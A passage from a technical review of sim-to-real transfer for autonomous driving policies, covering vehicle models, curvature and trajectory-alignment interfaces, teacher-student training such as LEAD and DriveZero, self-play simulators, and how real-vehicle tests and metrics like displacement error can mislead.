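Better images don't make other vehicles react to the policy. OmniDreams draws the vehicles where AlpaSim places them, so if their positions come from a recording, they still don't react. Making them react requires a traffic model that determines how each road user responds. Self-play simulators such as the one used in Tartu have such a model, but they produce no camera images.

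## Turning simulated control outputs into real vehicle motion

Class maps and realistic images make a policy's inputs resemble those it trained on, but a physical car may still respond differently to the policy's commands. A steering command that produced a tight turn in the simulator may produce a wide one on the road. Developers can choose outputs that mean the same thing on every vehicle, or they can run the simulated car during the drive and make the real car follow it.

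### The kinematic bicycle model

The Munich path follower and MILER both learned on the kinematic bicycle model, with one steerable front wheel and one fixed rear wheel. The simulator stores the position (x, y) of the rear axle's centre, the heading θ, the speed v and the steering angle γ. After each time step Δt it computes

- new x = x + Δt × v cos θ
- new y = y + Δt × v sin θ
- new θ = θ + Δt × (v / L) × tan γ

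where L is the wheelbase. The path follower's commands, an acceleration and a steering rate, change v and γ. MILER's policy instead commands how quickly the acceleration and the steering rate themselves change.

In one step the car travels v × Δt metres, so the last equation gives the change of heading per metre, which is the curvature:

κ = tan γ / L

The turning radius is L / tan γ, which does not depend on speed, so in this model a given steering angle produces the same curve at 10 kilometres per hour as at 100.

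### What the model leaves out

A real tyre produces sideways force only when it rolls at a slight angle to the direction it points. This angle grows with the force, and most production cars then turn wider than the formula predicts. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) compares the bicycle model with a much more detailed simulated vehicle on curves of different radii. The bicycle model remained valid as long as the sideways acceleration, v²/R for a curve of radius R, stayed below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

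The table gives the highest speed that meets this condition, using typical friction values.

| Road surface | Curve with a radius of 11.5 m | Curve with a radius of 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) | 26 km/h | 53 km/h |
| Wet asphalt (μ = 0.6) | 21 km/h | 44 km/h |
| Packed snow (μ = 0.2) | 12 km/h | 25 km/h |

Ordinary city driving on a dry road mostly stays within the limit. On snow, a normal turn at a junction can exceed it.

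The model also leaves out slope and load. On a 5% climb, gravity reduces acceleration by about 0.5 metres per second squared, a quarter of the maximum the Munich policy can request. A loaded van needs more throttle for the same acceleration, and the load changes how grip is split between the axles.

Steering delay matters even on a flat, dry road. If the wheels respond 0.2 seconds late at the start of a bend with a 50-metre radius, a car at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres straight ahead before it starts to turn. It then has a heading error of 2.3 degrees and drifts outwards at 0.4 metres per second until something corrects it. The survey *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats delay and computing time as a separate category alongside vehicle physics and sensing, and stresses that the three interact when a car's stability margin is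 small.

### The same steering command on two vehicles

The Wisconsin van turns less sharply than the simulated car for the same command because its wheels turn less far and its wheelbase is longer. The table shows the effect for a command of 0.2, which means 20% of the maximum wheel angle. That maximum is 70 degrees for the simulated car and 38.5 degrees for the van.

| Vehicle | Command | Wheel angle | Curvature | Turning radius |
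|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car (wheelbase 2.875 m) | 0.20 | 14.0° | 0.087 per metre | 11.5 m |
| Van (wheelbase 3.67 m), same command | 0.20 | 7.7° | 0.037 per metre | 27 m |
| Van, converted command | 0.46 | 17.7° | 0.087 per metre | 11.5 m |

The simulated car completes a right-angle turn in 18 metres. Over the same distance, the van given the unchanged command turns only 38 degrees, so it would be heading diagonally across the junction.

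### Curvature and speed as outputs

Huang and colleagues therefore had their policy output a target curvature and a target speed, and left the rest to software on the vehicle. The policy produces two numbers between −1 and 1. The program multiplies the first by a maximum curvature, and it maps the second to a speed between 0 and 35 kilometres per hour. To steer, it inverts the bicycle formula:

steering angle = arctan(L × κ)

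For the van and the turn above, this gives arctan(3.67 × 0.087), or 17.7 degrees. Dividing by the van's maximum of 38.5 degrees gives the command of 0.46 in the table.

The conversion can't make the van turn more tightly than its steering allows. In training, the simulated car had a maximum curvature of 0.96 per metre, or a turning radius of about 1 metre, while the van's minimum turning radius is 4.6 metres. The van must keep the same scale for the outputs to keep their meaning, so any steering output beyond about 0.23 holds the wheels at their stop.

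A PID controller turns the target speed into throttle and brake by adding three terms, which are proportional to the current speed error, the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error is changing. The accumulated term supplies the extra throttle that a hill or a heavy load requires, and the program limits it so that it doesn't build up while the vehicle can't respond. Because the van is heavier and its throttle responds differently, the team raised the three gains from 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1 in CARLA to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.15.

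Steering has no comparable correction. The formula computes an angle but doesn't check whether the van follows the requested curvature. If the van runs wide, the error shows up only in the policy's next map and waypoint inputs, and the policy has to steer back.

Calibrating a new vehicle takes about 30 minutes, half of it for the camera. Tuning the speed controller takes another 10 minutes, during which the team commands sudden speed changes on a straight road and watches the response. The wheelbase and maximum steering angle come from the vehicle manual. The procedure is quick because it covers little, and it does not measure steering delay or tyre slip.

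### What the interface costs

The new outputs caused the drop in success rate from 0.57 to 0.37 in the ablation described earlier. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other policies they had trained with different rewards. One had a hand-written reward that produced fast, abrupt driving, and its success rate fell from 0.63 to 0.20, or from about 19 successes in 30 episodes to 6. The other policy's rate barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.37.

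The team attributes the losses to a speed controller that cannot reproduce abrupt commands and to a conversion from curvature to steering that is strongly non-linear in tight turns. The most aggressive policy lost the most, which fits this explanation. But the team trained each policy only once with the new outputs, so part of the difference between the three may be due to chance.

The scale of the policy's output may be another cause. When the vehicle is driving nearly straight, a small change in the output changes the curvature more than twice as much as it did with the old steering command, which could make fine steering harder to learn. Lowering the maximum curvature would be an easy way to test this, and would also suit the van better.

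comma.ai made nearly the same choice for openpilot. According to Goff and colleagues, their policy outputs a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. This suits software that has to run on many models of production car. In training, a vehicle model turns these outputs into motion and simulates delayed steering and wind, among other effects, so the policy practises with a car that does not respond perfectly. Run in reverse, the same model calculates which outputs would produce a given path, and these become the training labels.

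### Trajectory alignment

A policy with curvature outputs still has to cope with however the real car responds. In their November 2025 paper, Steinecker and colleagues remove that burden by letting the policy drive a simulated car even when the real one is on the road. The method has five steps:

1. A policy learns by reinforcement learning to follow a path on the bicycle model. Its commands are an acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared and a steering rate of up to 0.5 radians per second. Commanding a rate instead of an angle means that the policy cannot ask the wheels to jump to a new position.
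2. The team records a million samples of this policy's driving, with noise added to the commands, and trains a second network to reproduce them (distillation). The second network predicts the next 40 pairs of commands, which cover four seconds.
3. At the start of a real drive, the program places a virtual car at the real car's pose. Every 0.1 seconds it applies the network's first pair of commands to the virtual car, using the bicycle model.
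4. Conventional controllers make the real car follow the virtual car's trajectory, staying one time step behind it.
5. If the real car falls more than two steps behind, the virtual car skips an update (a freeze step). If the real car overtakes the virtual one, the virtual car makes two updates at once (a fast-forward step).

The loss in step 2 multiplies a pose's weight by 0.8 for each 0.1 seconds into the future. A pose one second ahead counts about a tenth as much as the first, and one four seconds ahead counts less than a thousandth as much. This trains the far end of the prediction only weakly. The team intends that part mainly for supervision, such as checking for collisions.

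A Stanley controller, named after the Stanford robot car that won a desert race in 2005, handles the steering. In its standard form, with angles and offsets positive to the left, it is

steering angle = −(heading error) − arctan(k × e / v)

where e is the lateral offset from the trajectory and k a gain. The first term points the wheels along the trajectory and the second brings the car back to it. With k = 1 per second, a car 10 centimetres to the left at 5 metres per second gets a correction of 1.1 degrees to the right. At 10 metres per second it gets half as much, because a faster car needs a smaller angle to move sideways at the same rate.

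For speed, the real car's acceleration is the virtual car's acceleration, plus 1.5 times how far it trails its reference point, plus 1.0 times the speed difference. A real car that is 20 centimetres behind and 0.1 metres per second too slow gets an extra 0.4 metres per second squared.

### Tracking errors on the test track

The team measured how well the real car followed the virtual one on the 1.9-kilometre route. The drive took about 220 seconds, with an average speed of 31 kilometres per hour and a top speed of about 40.

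| Difference between the real car and its reference | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 2.9 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Along the path | 6.8 cm | 50.0 cm |
| Speed | 0.11 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

All three maxima occurred as the car set off. Freeze steps appeared in the first three seconds and fast-forward steps in the last three. This is expected because the tolerance is one time step in either direction, which is 1 metre at 10 metres per second but only 5 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second, so small errors trigger these steps when the car is slow.

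These errors do not show whether the trajectory itself was good, and the team did not analyse that. The paper also includes no run without alignment for comparison.

In their 2026 work on MILER, Steinecker and colleagues drove the heavier of their two vehicles with and without alignment. When they applied the policy's commands directly, the vehicle sometimes oscillated strongly and carried out manoeuvres late. On the first curve of the track, it drove towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it. With alignment, it drove the track without human intervention. They do not report how many direct runs they made. They also did not test a curvature interface like the Wisconsin one, so it is unknown how much of the benefit a simpler conversion would bring.

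Alignment also made one policy work on two vehicles. The team trained with a wheelbase of 2.60 metres, and the heavier vehicle's is 2.86 metres. If both vehicles received the same steering angle, the heavier one would turn about 9% less sharply. With alignment they receive a trajectory, and each vehicle's controller computes the steering angle needed to follow it. The simulated car only has to be less agile than both real ones, so the team limited its steering angle, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

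### Shifting the map to the virtual car

The 2025 system received only waypoints and the car's own state, which are easy to express relative to a virtual car. MILER also receives a top-down map from real sensors, centred on the real car. If the policy used that map unchanged, every obstacle would be slightly out of place relative to the virtual car it is steering.

The program therefore moves and rotates the map and the route waypoints into the virtual car's frame, using the same formula that converts recorded positions into waypoint labels. Suppose the virtual car is 1 metre ahead of the real one and 10 centimetres to its left, and points 2 degrees further left. A post 15 metres straight ahead of the real car is then 14 metres ahead of the virtual one and 0.6 metres to its right.

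Rotating a square map leaves empty corners that never occur in training. MILER avoids them by cropping the map to a circle, which it shrinks by the largest distance it expects between the two cars. The simulator applies the same crop, so the policy's input has the same shape in simulation and in the real world.

A camera image can't be shifted like this, because the view from another position has to be rendered. A policy that takes images directly would need one of the reconstruction methods described earlier to run live in the car.

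### Waypoint outputs

A policy can also output waypoints and leave the steering to a controller, as on Müller's model truck. Like curvature, waypoints mean the same thing on every vehicle. They also describe the path ahead, so the controller can begin a turn early to make up for a steering delay, which it can't do with a single curvature value.

With ordinary waypoint outputs, each new plan usually starts at the real car's current position, so if the car has drifted 10 centimetres, the new plan starts 10 centimetres off and the policy has to steer back. In trajectory alignment, the plan continues from the virtual car's position and the controller corrects the drift. The controller therefore needs a continuous measurement of the real car's pose relative to the virtual car's, which the Munich car got from its high-precision positioning system. In *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap*, Rodríguez-Vidal,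 Villalonga and colleagues (2026) list reduced dependence on precise positioning as a reason to prefer policies that output steering, throttle and brake directly.

The bicycle model can convert between waypoints and control outputs. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) uses it to turn recorded waypoints into accelerations and curvatures for training, because its dataset contains no commands. Predicting these values gave smaller position errors over long horizons than predicting waypoints, though only in open loop. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues instead use the model to turn their network's throttle, steering and brake outputs into a path, which they compare with the recorded path during training. This raised a baseline's driving score on Bench2Drive by up to 61%.

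Neither result involves a physical car. The second also does not correct the geometric mismatch, because the conversion assumes a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a maximum steering angle of 34 degrees. On the Wisconsin van, the network's steering commands would again produce the wrong curves.

### More accurate vehicle models

Another approach is to train on a simulated car that behaves more like the real one. Steinecker and colleagues cite a 2023 project that used a detailed digital twin, but object that such a twin takes a lot of engineering and computing and may still be inaccurate in some conditions. They also cite a 2022 project that trained a network to imitate the real car's response, but consider such models specific to one vehicle and sensitive to changes in mass, tyres and road surface.

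Measurements on a real car partly support them. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, compared four models that include tyre slip with about 45 minutes of driving in an Audi A6. They reset each model to the car's true state every 0.02 seconds and measured its error one step later. On drives where sideways acceleration peaked above 0.5 g, the mean error in sideways speed rose from 0.020 to 0.038 metres per second for the simplest model, and from 0.012 to 0.018 for the most detailed.

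The detailed models are clearly better, but they too get worse in the same conditions. The choice of tyre model mattered more than whether the simulated car had two wheels or four, so extra detail is most valuable in the tyres, whose behaviour changes with weather and wear.

A better controller can make the simulator's remaining errors more visible. García Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues (*Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control*, 2023) ran the same steering controller in CARLA and on a Citroën C4 in real traffic, on a 3-kilometre circuit with tight curves and roundabouts. With the first version of the controller, the lateral error on the tightest curve was 0.42 metres on the road and 0.32 in simulation, and the correlation between real and simulated errors was at least 0.91 on the circuit's bends. An improved version cut the errors on the tightest curve to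 0.14 metres on the road and 0.09 in simulation, but the correlations fell to between 0.50 and 0.81.

García Daza and colleagues blame the bicycle model and some features of CARLA. Measurement noise may also have contributed, because on two bends the simulated error was only 2 centimetres, about the precision of the positioning system. Either way, a simulator that predicts a controller's large errors well may not help much in removing the small ones.

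### Where the methods reach their limits

Both methods were tested on roads at well below the limits of tyre grip. The Wisconsin van drove at roughly 1 to 3 metres per second on straight or gently curved streets, where tyres barely slip and the bicycle formula is almost exact. MILER's vehicles reached a sideways acceleration of 2.19 metres per second squared. By the 0.5μg rule, the model is valid at that acceleration on any road with a friction coefficient above 0.45, which includes wet asphalt but not snow.

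The limits that make MILER's policy transferable prevent it from braking hard. It needs 21.4 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is possible on dry asphalt, stops from that speed in about 4.3 metres, plus the distance it travels during the reaction time. If a child runs into the road 10 metres ahead, the policy cannot stop in time even though the car could, so the vehicle needs a separate emergency system.

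Such a system would have to work together with the alignment. A freeze step skips the virtual car's update, which presumably leaves its speed unchanged. After an emergency stop, the virtual car's position would be fixed, but its stored speed would still be 30 kilometres per hour, and the speed controller would try to match it. The program would need to reset the virtual car before giving control back.

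Sliding is harder to handle because freeze and fast-forward steps correct only the distance along the path. Suppose the real car slides 1 metre to the right on ice while the virtual car stays in the middle of the lane. The policy's map and waypoints are centred on the virtual car, so its inputs show a car driving normally and it does not correct for the slide. Only the Stanley controller responds, by steering further left, which achieves little when the front tyres are already sliding. A policy that received the map from the real car's position would have the kerb in the right place, but it too would have trained on a car that never slides.

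Steinecker and colleagues acknowledge that alignment may fail in conditions such as drifting. They propose restarting the virtual car from the real car's pose whenever the two cars' sideways positions differ by more than a threshold. This would correct the policy's inputs, but the steering command could jump mid-skid.

Smaller differences matter in narrow gaps. If the policy steers the virtual car past a post with 20 centimetres to spare, a real car that is 10 centimetres closer to the post has only half that clearance. Training with a wider virtual car would restore the margin, but the vehicle would then avoid some gaps that it could fit through.

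## Training without human waypoint labels

Steinecker's cars stayed within centimetres of their planned paths, but that accuracy is useful only if the policy plans good paths. A teacher policy with access to simulator state can label any scene developers give it, including the off-path positions and alternative routes that human recordings lack. Some rewards also need no labelled path, and a real car can measure a few of them itself.

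### A teacher with simulator state, a student with sensors

Teacher-student training, which researchers also call privileged distillation, works as follows:

1. Developers build a teacher that receives simulator state. The teacher can be a hand-written program or a network that learned by reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher drives, and the simulator records what the car's cameras would show at each moment.
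3. The student, a second network, receives only the sensor data. Training moves its predicted waypoints towards those of the teacher.
4. The developers discard the teacher, and the student drives alone.

This split separates learning to drive from learning to see. The teacher does not need to recognise pedestrians in images, so it can learn in a fast simulator that does not render images. It can also label positions that the student reaches by mistake, as in DAgger.

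*Learning by Cheating* (2019) gave the method its popular name, and its camera-only student completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark. In Roach (2021), the teacher learned by reinforcement learning in CARLA, and the student drove with a single camera.

### What the teacher knows and the student cannot see

The method's main flaw is that the teacher acts on information the student doesn't have. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van, 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The teacher knows about the pedestrian and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 25 metres. The student's camera shows an empty road until the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead.

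By that point the teacher has slowed to 6.3 metres per second, but the student is still travelling at 10, so it has to brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop in the same place. It has no example of this, because the teacher never reached that point at full speed. If the student copies the teacher's gentle braking, it hits the pedestrian at 7.2 metres per second.

More recordings of the same kind don't help, because most parked vans hide nobody and the images look the same whether or not a pedestrian is there. If one van in 100 hides a pedestrian and training minimises the squared error, the student learns to slow down by about 1% as much as the teacher does when it detects one.

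Nguyen and colleagues call this visibility asymmetry. They identified two more mismatches and changed the teacher or the student to reduce each one. The resulting teacher is called LEAD.

| Mismatch | The teacher's information | The student's information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | All road users, even hidden ones | What its sensors show | The teacher ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, and allows for weather and darkness |
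| Uncertainty | Exact speeds and accelerations | Rough estimates | The teacher brakes near visible hazards, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across oncoming traffic |
| Intent | A dense route | One distant target point | The student receives three target points |

The team measured the effect in CARLA with a student that uses cameras and lidar. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Each figure is an average over three trained networks.

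| Version | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Teacher adjusted to what the student can observe | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Also: the student's planner receives the target point together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Also: three target points, with earlier switching | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The second row is the best evidence that the teacher's extra knowledge hurts the student. The student's design and the amount of data stayed the same, and the new teacher drives about as well as the old one (both score 73 on the long routes), so the improvement must come from demonstrations that are easier to copy. On the long routes, the gain from three target points is within the variation between training runs.

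The third row concerns the target-point shortcut described earlier. The old student refined its path in a small module at the end of the network, where the target point strongly influenced the result. When the point lay in the next lane, the student steered towards it despite the traffic. Removing the module reduced this, but the student now leaves its route more often because it no longer steers back towards the points.

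With more data and sensors, the student scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive, close to the teacher's 96.8. However, it completed only 87% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 97% for the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to the build-up of errors, since the student learned from recordings rather than from its own mistakes.

The student also generalises poorly to new roads. On the long routes of CARLA's Town 13, its distance-adjusted score was 14.7 when the training data included that town and 4.0 when it did not. The original teacher scored 58.5 on the same measure.

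The team used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, to test whether CARLA data helps a policy drive from real images. The policy plans four seconds ahead from recorded camera images, and a program scores the plan in a simplified simulation. Extra training on CARLA images raised the score from 85.4 to 86.4 on the first version of the benchmark and from 28.3 to 31.4 on the harder second version. This training used only CARLA's object and scene labels, because LEAD's driving style differs from the human drivers' style. Closed-loop tests on a physical car remain future work.

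### How DriveZero turns recordings into worlds

LEAD is a hand-written program that drives in fictional towns. For DriveZero, Wang's team at the car maker Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train a teacher, DriveRL, in simulations built from nuPlan, a public dataset of real driving recordings. The dataset includes lane maps and the tracks of surrounding road users.

For each of 922,703 recorded scenes, the simulator loads the map, traffic lights and road users, and DriveRL drives for up to 22 seconds. In half of the simulated worlds, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the other half, they follow a rule that keeps them a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Occasionally a vehicle ahead brakes as hard as 10 metres per second squared, which rarely happens in the recordings.

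A recorded vehicle that enters the scene late could appear on top of the car if DriveRL has taken a different path from the human driver. The simulator therefore adds the vehicle only if the car is within 5 metres and 20 degrees of its own recorded pose and adding the vehicle would not cause a collision.

The reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here h is the penalty for a serious event, which is −1 for a collision and starts at −2 for leaving the road. The value of d is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus of 0.5 for first reaching a goal. The six scores q lie between 0 and 1 and cover crossing lanes, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a comfort score of 0.2 limits the product to at most 0.2. This term adds up to 1 over a perfect run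 of 110 steps, so a single collision cancels it.

Training ran 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours. That amounts to about 330 years of driving if every run lasted its full length.

### DriveRL's nuPlan score

DriveRL averaged 93.57 out of 100 on nuPlan's closed-loop benchmark, over three sets of test scenes, each with reactive and non-reactive traffic. This score includes a search at each driving decision, which compares 64 possible commands by simulating five steps ahead and replaces DriveRL's preferred command only if another looks clearly better. Without the search, the average is 93.01.

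Replaying the human driver's recorded path averages 83.1 on the same tests, but the reactive half of them is unfair to the human because the other vehicles change their behaviour and the replayed car cannot respond. With non-reactive traffic, the human scores 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0, and DriveRL scores 95.5, 91.1 and 95.9. DriveRL also trained on a reward that resembles the benchmark's criteria of progress, safety, rule-following and comfort, whereas the human drivers were not trying to maximise a score.

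The nuPlan result is for the teacher, which receives a list of object positions and a lane map, so it does not measure how well a camera-only policy drives.

### DriveZero's camera-only student

The student, DriveZero, receives images from four cameras, the car's own motion and a navigation command. DriveRL starts from each recorded state and drives for four seconds in simulation, and its path becomes the student's label. The student proposes 64 paths, and training moves only the closest one towards the label, so the others can represent different choices. A second part of the network learns to predict a score for each proposal, and on the road the student would follow the one with the highest predicted score.

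The student does not need rendered images because each recorded moment comes with real ones. However, those images show only the views from the human driver's path, so Wang's team also trained a version with 237,000 additional simulated scenes.

| Benchmark | Student | With simulated scenes | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 for the human driver |
| NAVSIM, second version | 51.5 | 57.1 | 54.6 for the best earlier camera policy |
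| HUGSIM, closed-loop driving in reconstructed real scenes | 39.4 | 46.6 | 38.5 for the best earlier policy |

DriveZero beats the human driver on NAVSIM by making more progress, but it is slightly less safe. The version with simulated scenes scored 92.5 for progress and 99.2 for collisions, compared with the human's 87.5 and 100. On HUGSIM, without further training, the same version completed only 55% of the average route.

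The second version of NAVSIM also tests plans from positions away from the recorded path. The simulated scenes raised the score at these positions from 60.8 to 69.1 but slightly lowered the score at the recorded positions. This suggests that the student benefits from seeing off-path views, as NVIDIA's and comma.ai's policies did.

A smaller network scored 93.92 on NAVSIM when trained on human paths and a slightly lower 93.61 when trained on DriveRL's paths. Its score rose to 94.41 when DriveRL also generated training paths to other destinations from the same scene, which a human recording cannot supply. These differences are small, and NAVSIM scores are already close to the maximum.

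### The annotations DriveZero still needs

DriveZero does without human waypoint labels but still depends on detailed annotations of real scenes:

- the position, size and movement of the surrounding road users
- a map with lane centrelines and road edges
- the state of the traffic lights
- goals for DriveRL, which come from positions the human driver later reached.

Through the goals, human driving still influences where the teacher goes, though not how it gets there. The student's score predictions also require the annotations, because a program has to check every proposed path for collisions and lane departures.

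A human waypoint label needs only the car's own motion, so DriveZero replaces one of the easiest labels to obtain with harder ones. The benefit is that developers get several valid paths for each scene, from a driving policy that has learned to recover from its own mistakes. The method makes most sense for companies that already have software to label their recordings, while a university with one camera on a car would gain little from it.

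All the results for the camera-only student come from benchmarks, and Wang reports no road trial of it. In the road demonstration described earlier, DriveRL drove the car using inputs from the car's perception software.

### Self-play on synthetic roads

Self-play can also remove the need for recorded driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, an Apple simulator that runs 38,400 worlds in parallel. Each world has up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network of 6 million parameters. The simulator randomly stretches, shears and mirrors its eight synthetic maps, which together contain 136 kilometres of lanes.

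Each road user gets random weights for the reward terms, such as reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane. As a result, some drive cautiously, others often run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it controls but not those of its neighbours, so it has to learn to handle drivers with unknown intentions.

A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on eight GPUs. The team estimates a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the full run.

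The same policy then beat the best earlier systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. It had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios. The team attributes nine of them to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who did not react to the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, it blames the policy for five of 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team judged fault itself, so a stricter reviewer might blame the policy for more collisions.

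The policy also averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, but this was in self-play, where all the other drivers were copies of the same network. The copies had learned together how to merge and yield. Human drivers have other habits, so this figure is weak evidence of safety among people.

As in *TerraZero*, the "zero-shot" results of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues involve no physical car. "Zero-shot" here means that the team did no further training for any of the three benchmarks. Each benchmark gave the policy the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles, points along the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. nuPlan and Waymax derive this information from real sensor data, so it contains some errors. The observation gap remains, however, because the policy never has to find a vehicle in a camera image.

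Other groups have since tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW. Sisask and colleagues in Tartu did not reach its performance, though one of their policies trained on only about a fifteenth as much driving. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, presents an open-source version from the car-parts company Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University. They trained it entirely on synthetic data in CARLA's maps and report that it matches GIGAFLOW and DriveZero on planning benchmarks. It uses the original training recipe but needs one graphics processor instead of eight, which makes this kind of training feasible for a university. Its benchmarks also give the policy object states.

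Developers have several ways to get from such a policy to one that uses cameras. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a teacher with access to object states trains a student on simply drawn images while the student drives in self-play, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes, unlike DriveZero's student. Their scores on the second version of NAVSIM are still close, at 50.1 for the self-play student and 51.5 for DriveZero without simulated scenes.

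The October 2026 version of *TerraTransfer* also trains a camera student from a self-play teacher, but it uses nuPlan's real lane maps. The simulator places vehicles at random along the lane centres and gives them goals 20 to 100 metres ahead, so this stage uses no recorded paths, goals or traffic. Yin et al. use no teacher and train the policy on rendered camera views from the start. Rendered images still differ from real ones, so training on them reintroduces the observation gap.

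### Rewards a real car can measure

All the rewards in these simulators use lane geometry, which makes them difficult to compute on the road. DriveRL's terms show which parts a real car could measure without a map or precise positioning:

| Reward term | What a real car needs |
|---|---|
| Comfort | An inertial sensor |
| Time to collision | Radar, lidar or a good camera estimate |
| Speeding | A map of speed limits or reliable sign recognition |
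| Lane crossing, distance from the lane centre and kerb | A reference path with precise positioning, or reliable lane detection |

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used no lane terms in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, a title KE:SAI later reused for its training recipe. They rewarded the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took over. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the driver intervened, so the rewards added up to that distance.

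The car learned to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road using one camera. Training started from a random network and ran entirely on the car's computer. The best version first compressed each image into a short list of numbers. It learned in 11 episodes, or about 15 minutes of driving, and then drove the whole stretch without an intervention. A version that learned directly from the images took 35 episodes and needed one intervention in the test.

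This reward has no term for the lane centre, but it can still teach the policy to stay near it. When the car drifts towards the edge, the driver soon takes over and the car loses the distance it would have covered afterwards. The policy gradually learns that positions near the edge lead to shorter drives.

When the reward depends on a safety driver's decision to intervene, a nervous driver trains a different policy from a relaxed one. The policy also receives no penalty for staying half a metre off-centre if this never worries the driver. Learning slows as the policy improves because interventions become rare. A policy that needs one every 500 kilometres gets only one correction over that distance, whereas a reward based on lateral offset gives feedback at every step.

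A general-purpose model can now drive a real car slowly without driving-specific training. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let language models control a Toyota Corolla on a 135-metre cone course, with a person ready to brake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, at about 0.4 metres per second.

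## How transfer is tested on real vehicles

Most policies that learn to drive in a simulator never control a real vehicle. In a review of roughly 100 papers, Delavari and colleagues write that "the overwhelming majority of deep-RL driving studies remain confined to simulation" (deep RL is reinforcement learning with neural networks). Results are also hard to compare, because the papers use 95 different performance measures. Teams that do test on a real car mostly rely on a few measures, each of which can make a policy look better than it is.

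### What the tests measure

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between interventions | Distance driven, divided by the number of takeovers | Depends on the road and on how soon the safety driver takes over |
| Share driven autonomously | Time or distance under the policy's control, divided by the total | A short, dangerous takeover barely changes it |
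| Success rate | Trials completed without a takeover, divided by all trials | Depends on how hard the trials are |
| Open-loop displacement error | Average distance between the planned positions and those of a recorded driver | Ignores the consequences of an error |
| Closed-loop simulated score | Progress along a simulated route, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road | Only as good as the simulator |

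In 2016, NVIDIA reported that its car drove autonomously 98% of the time, which corresponds to about 12 interventions an hour. This measure can mislead because it doesn't reflect how dangerous each error was. A car that drifts slightly towards the kerb 12 times an hour gets the same figure as one that heads for oncoming traffic 12 times an hour.

### Why displacement error misleads

For a plan with N points, the average displacement error is

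ADE = (1/N) × Σ √((x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²)

where (x̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ) is a planned position and (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the recorded driver's position at the same moment. KE:SAI illustrates the problem with a recording of a car at 100 kilometres per hour. One plan stays in the lane but slows to 70, and its error is 18.75 metres. Another keeps the speed and swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, and its error is only 0.90 metres.

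The first figure is easy to reproduce. The speeds differ by 8.33 metres per second, and if the plan has one point every half second for four seconds, the points lie 2.25 seconds ahead on average. Multiplying the two gives 18.75 metres. Errors along the road grow quickly at high speed, whereas a sideways error of less than 2 metres can cause a crash.

Published results also show a weak link between displacement error and closed-loop driving performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the displacement errors of seven driving systems with their closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive. The system with the smallest error had the second-lowest driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but recalculating it from the seven pairs of numbers listed gives about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value can be distinguished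 from chance.

### NAVSIM and the AlpaSim challenge

NAVSIM scores what would happen if the car followed the plan for four seconds. The first version uses the formula

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the road. The other three terms run from 0 to 1 and measure time to collision, comfort and progress. A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 60% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 3) / 12, or 0.83. A plan that leaves the road scores zero, even if its path stays close to the recorded one.

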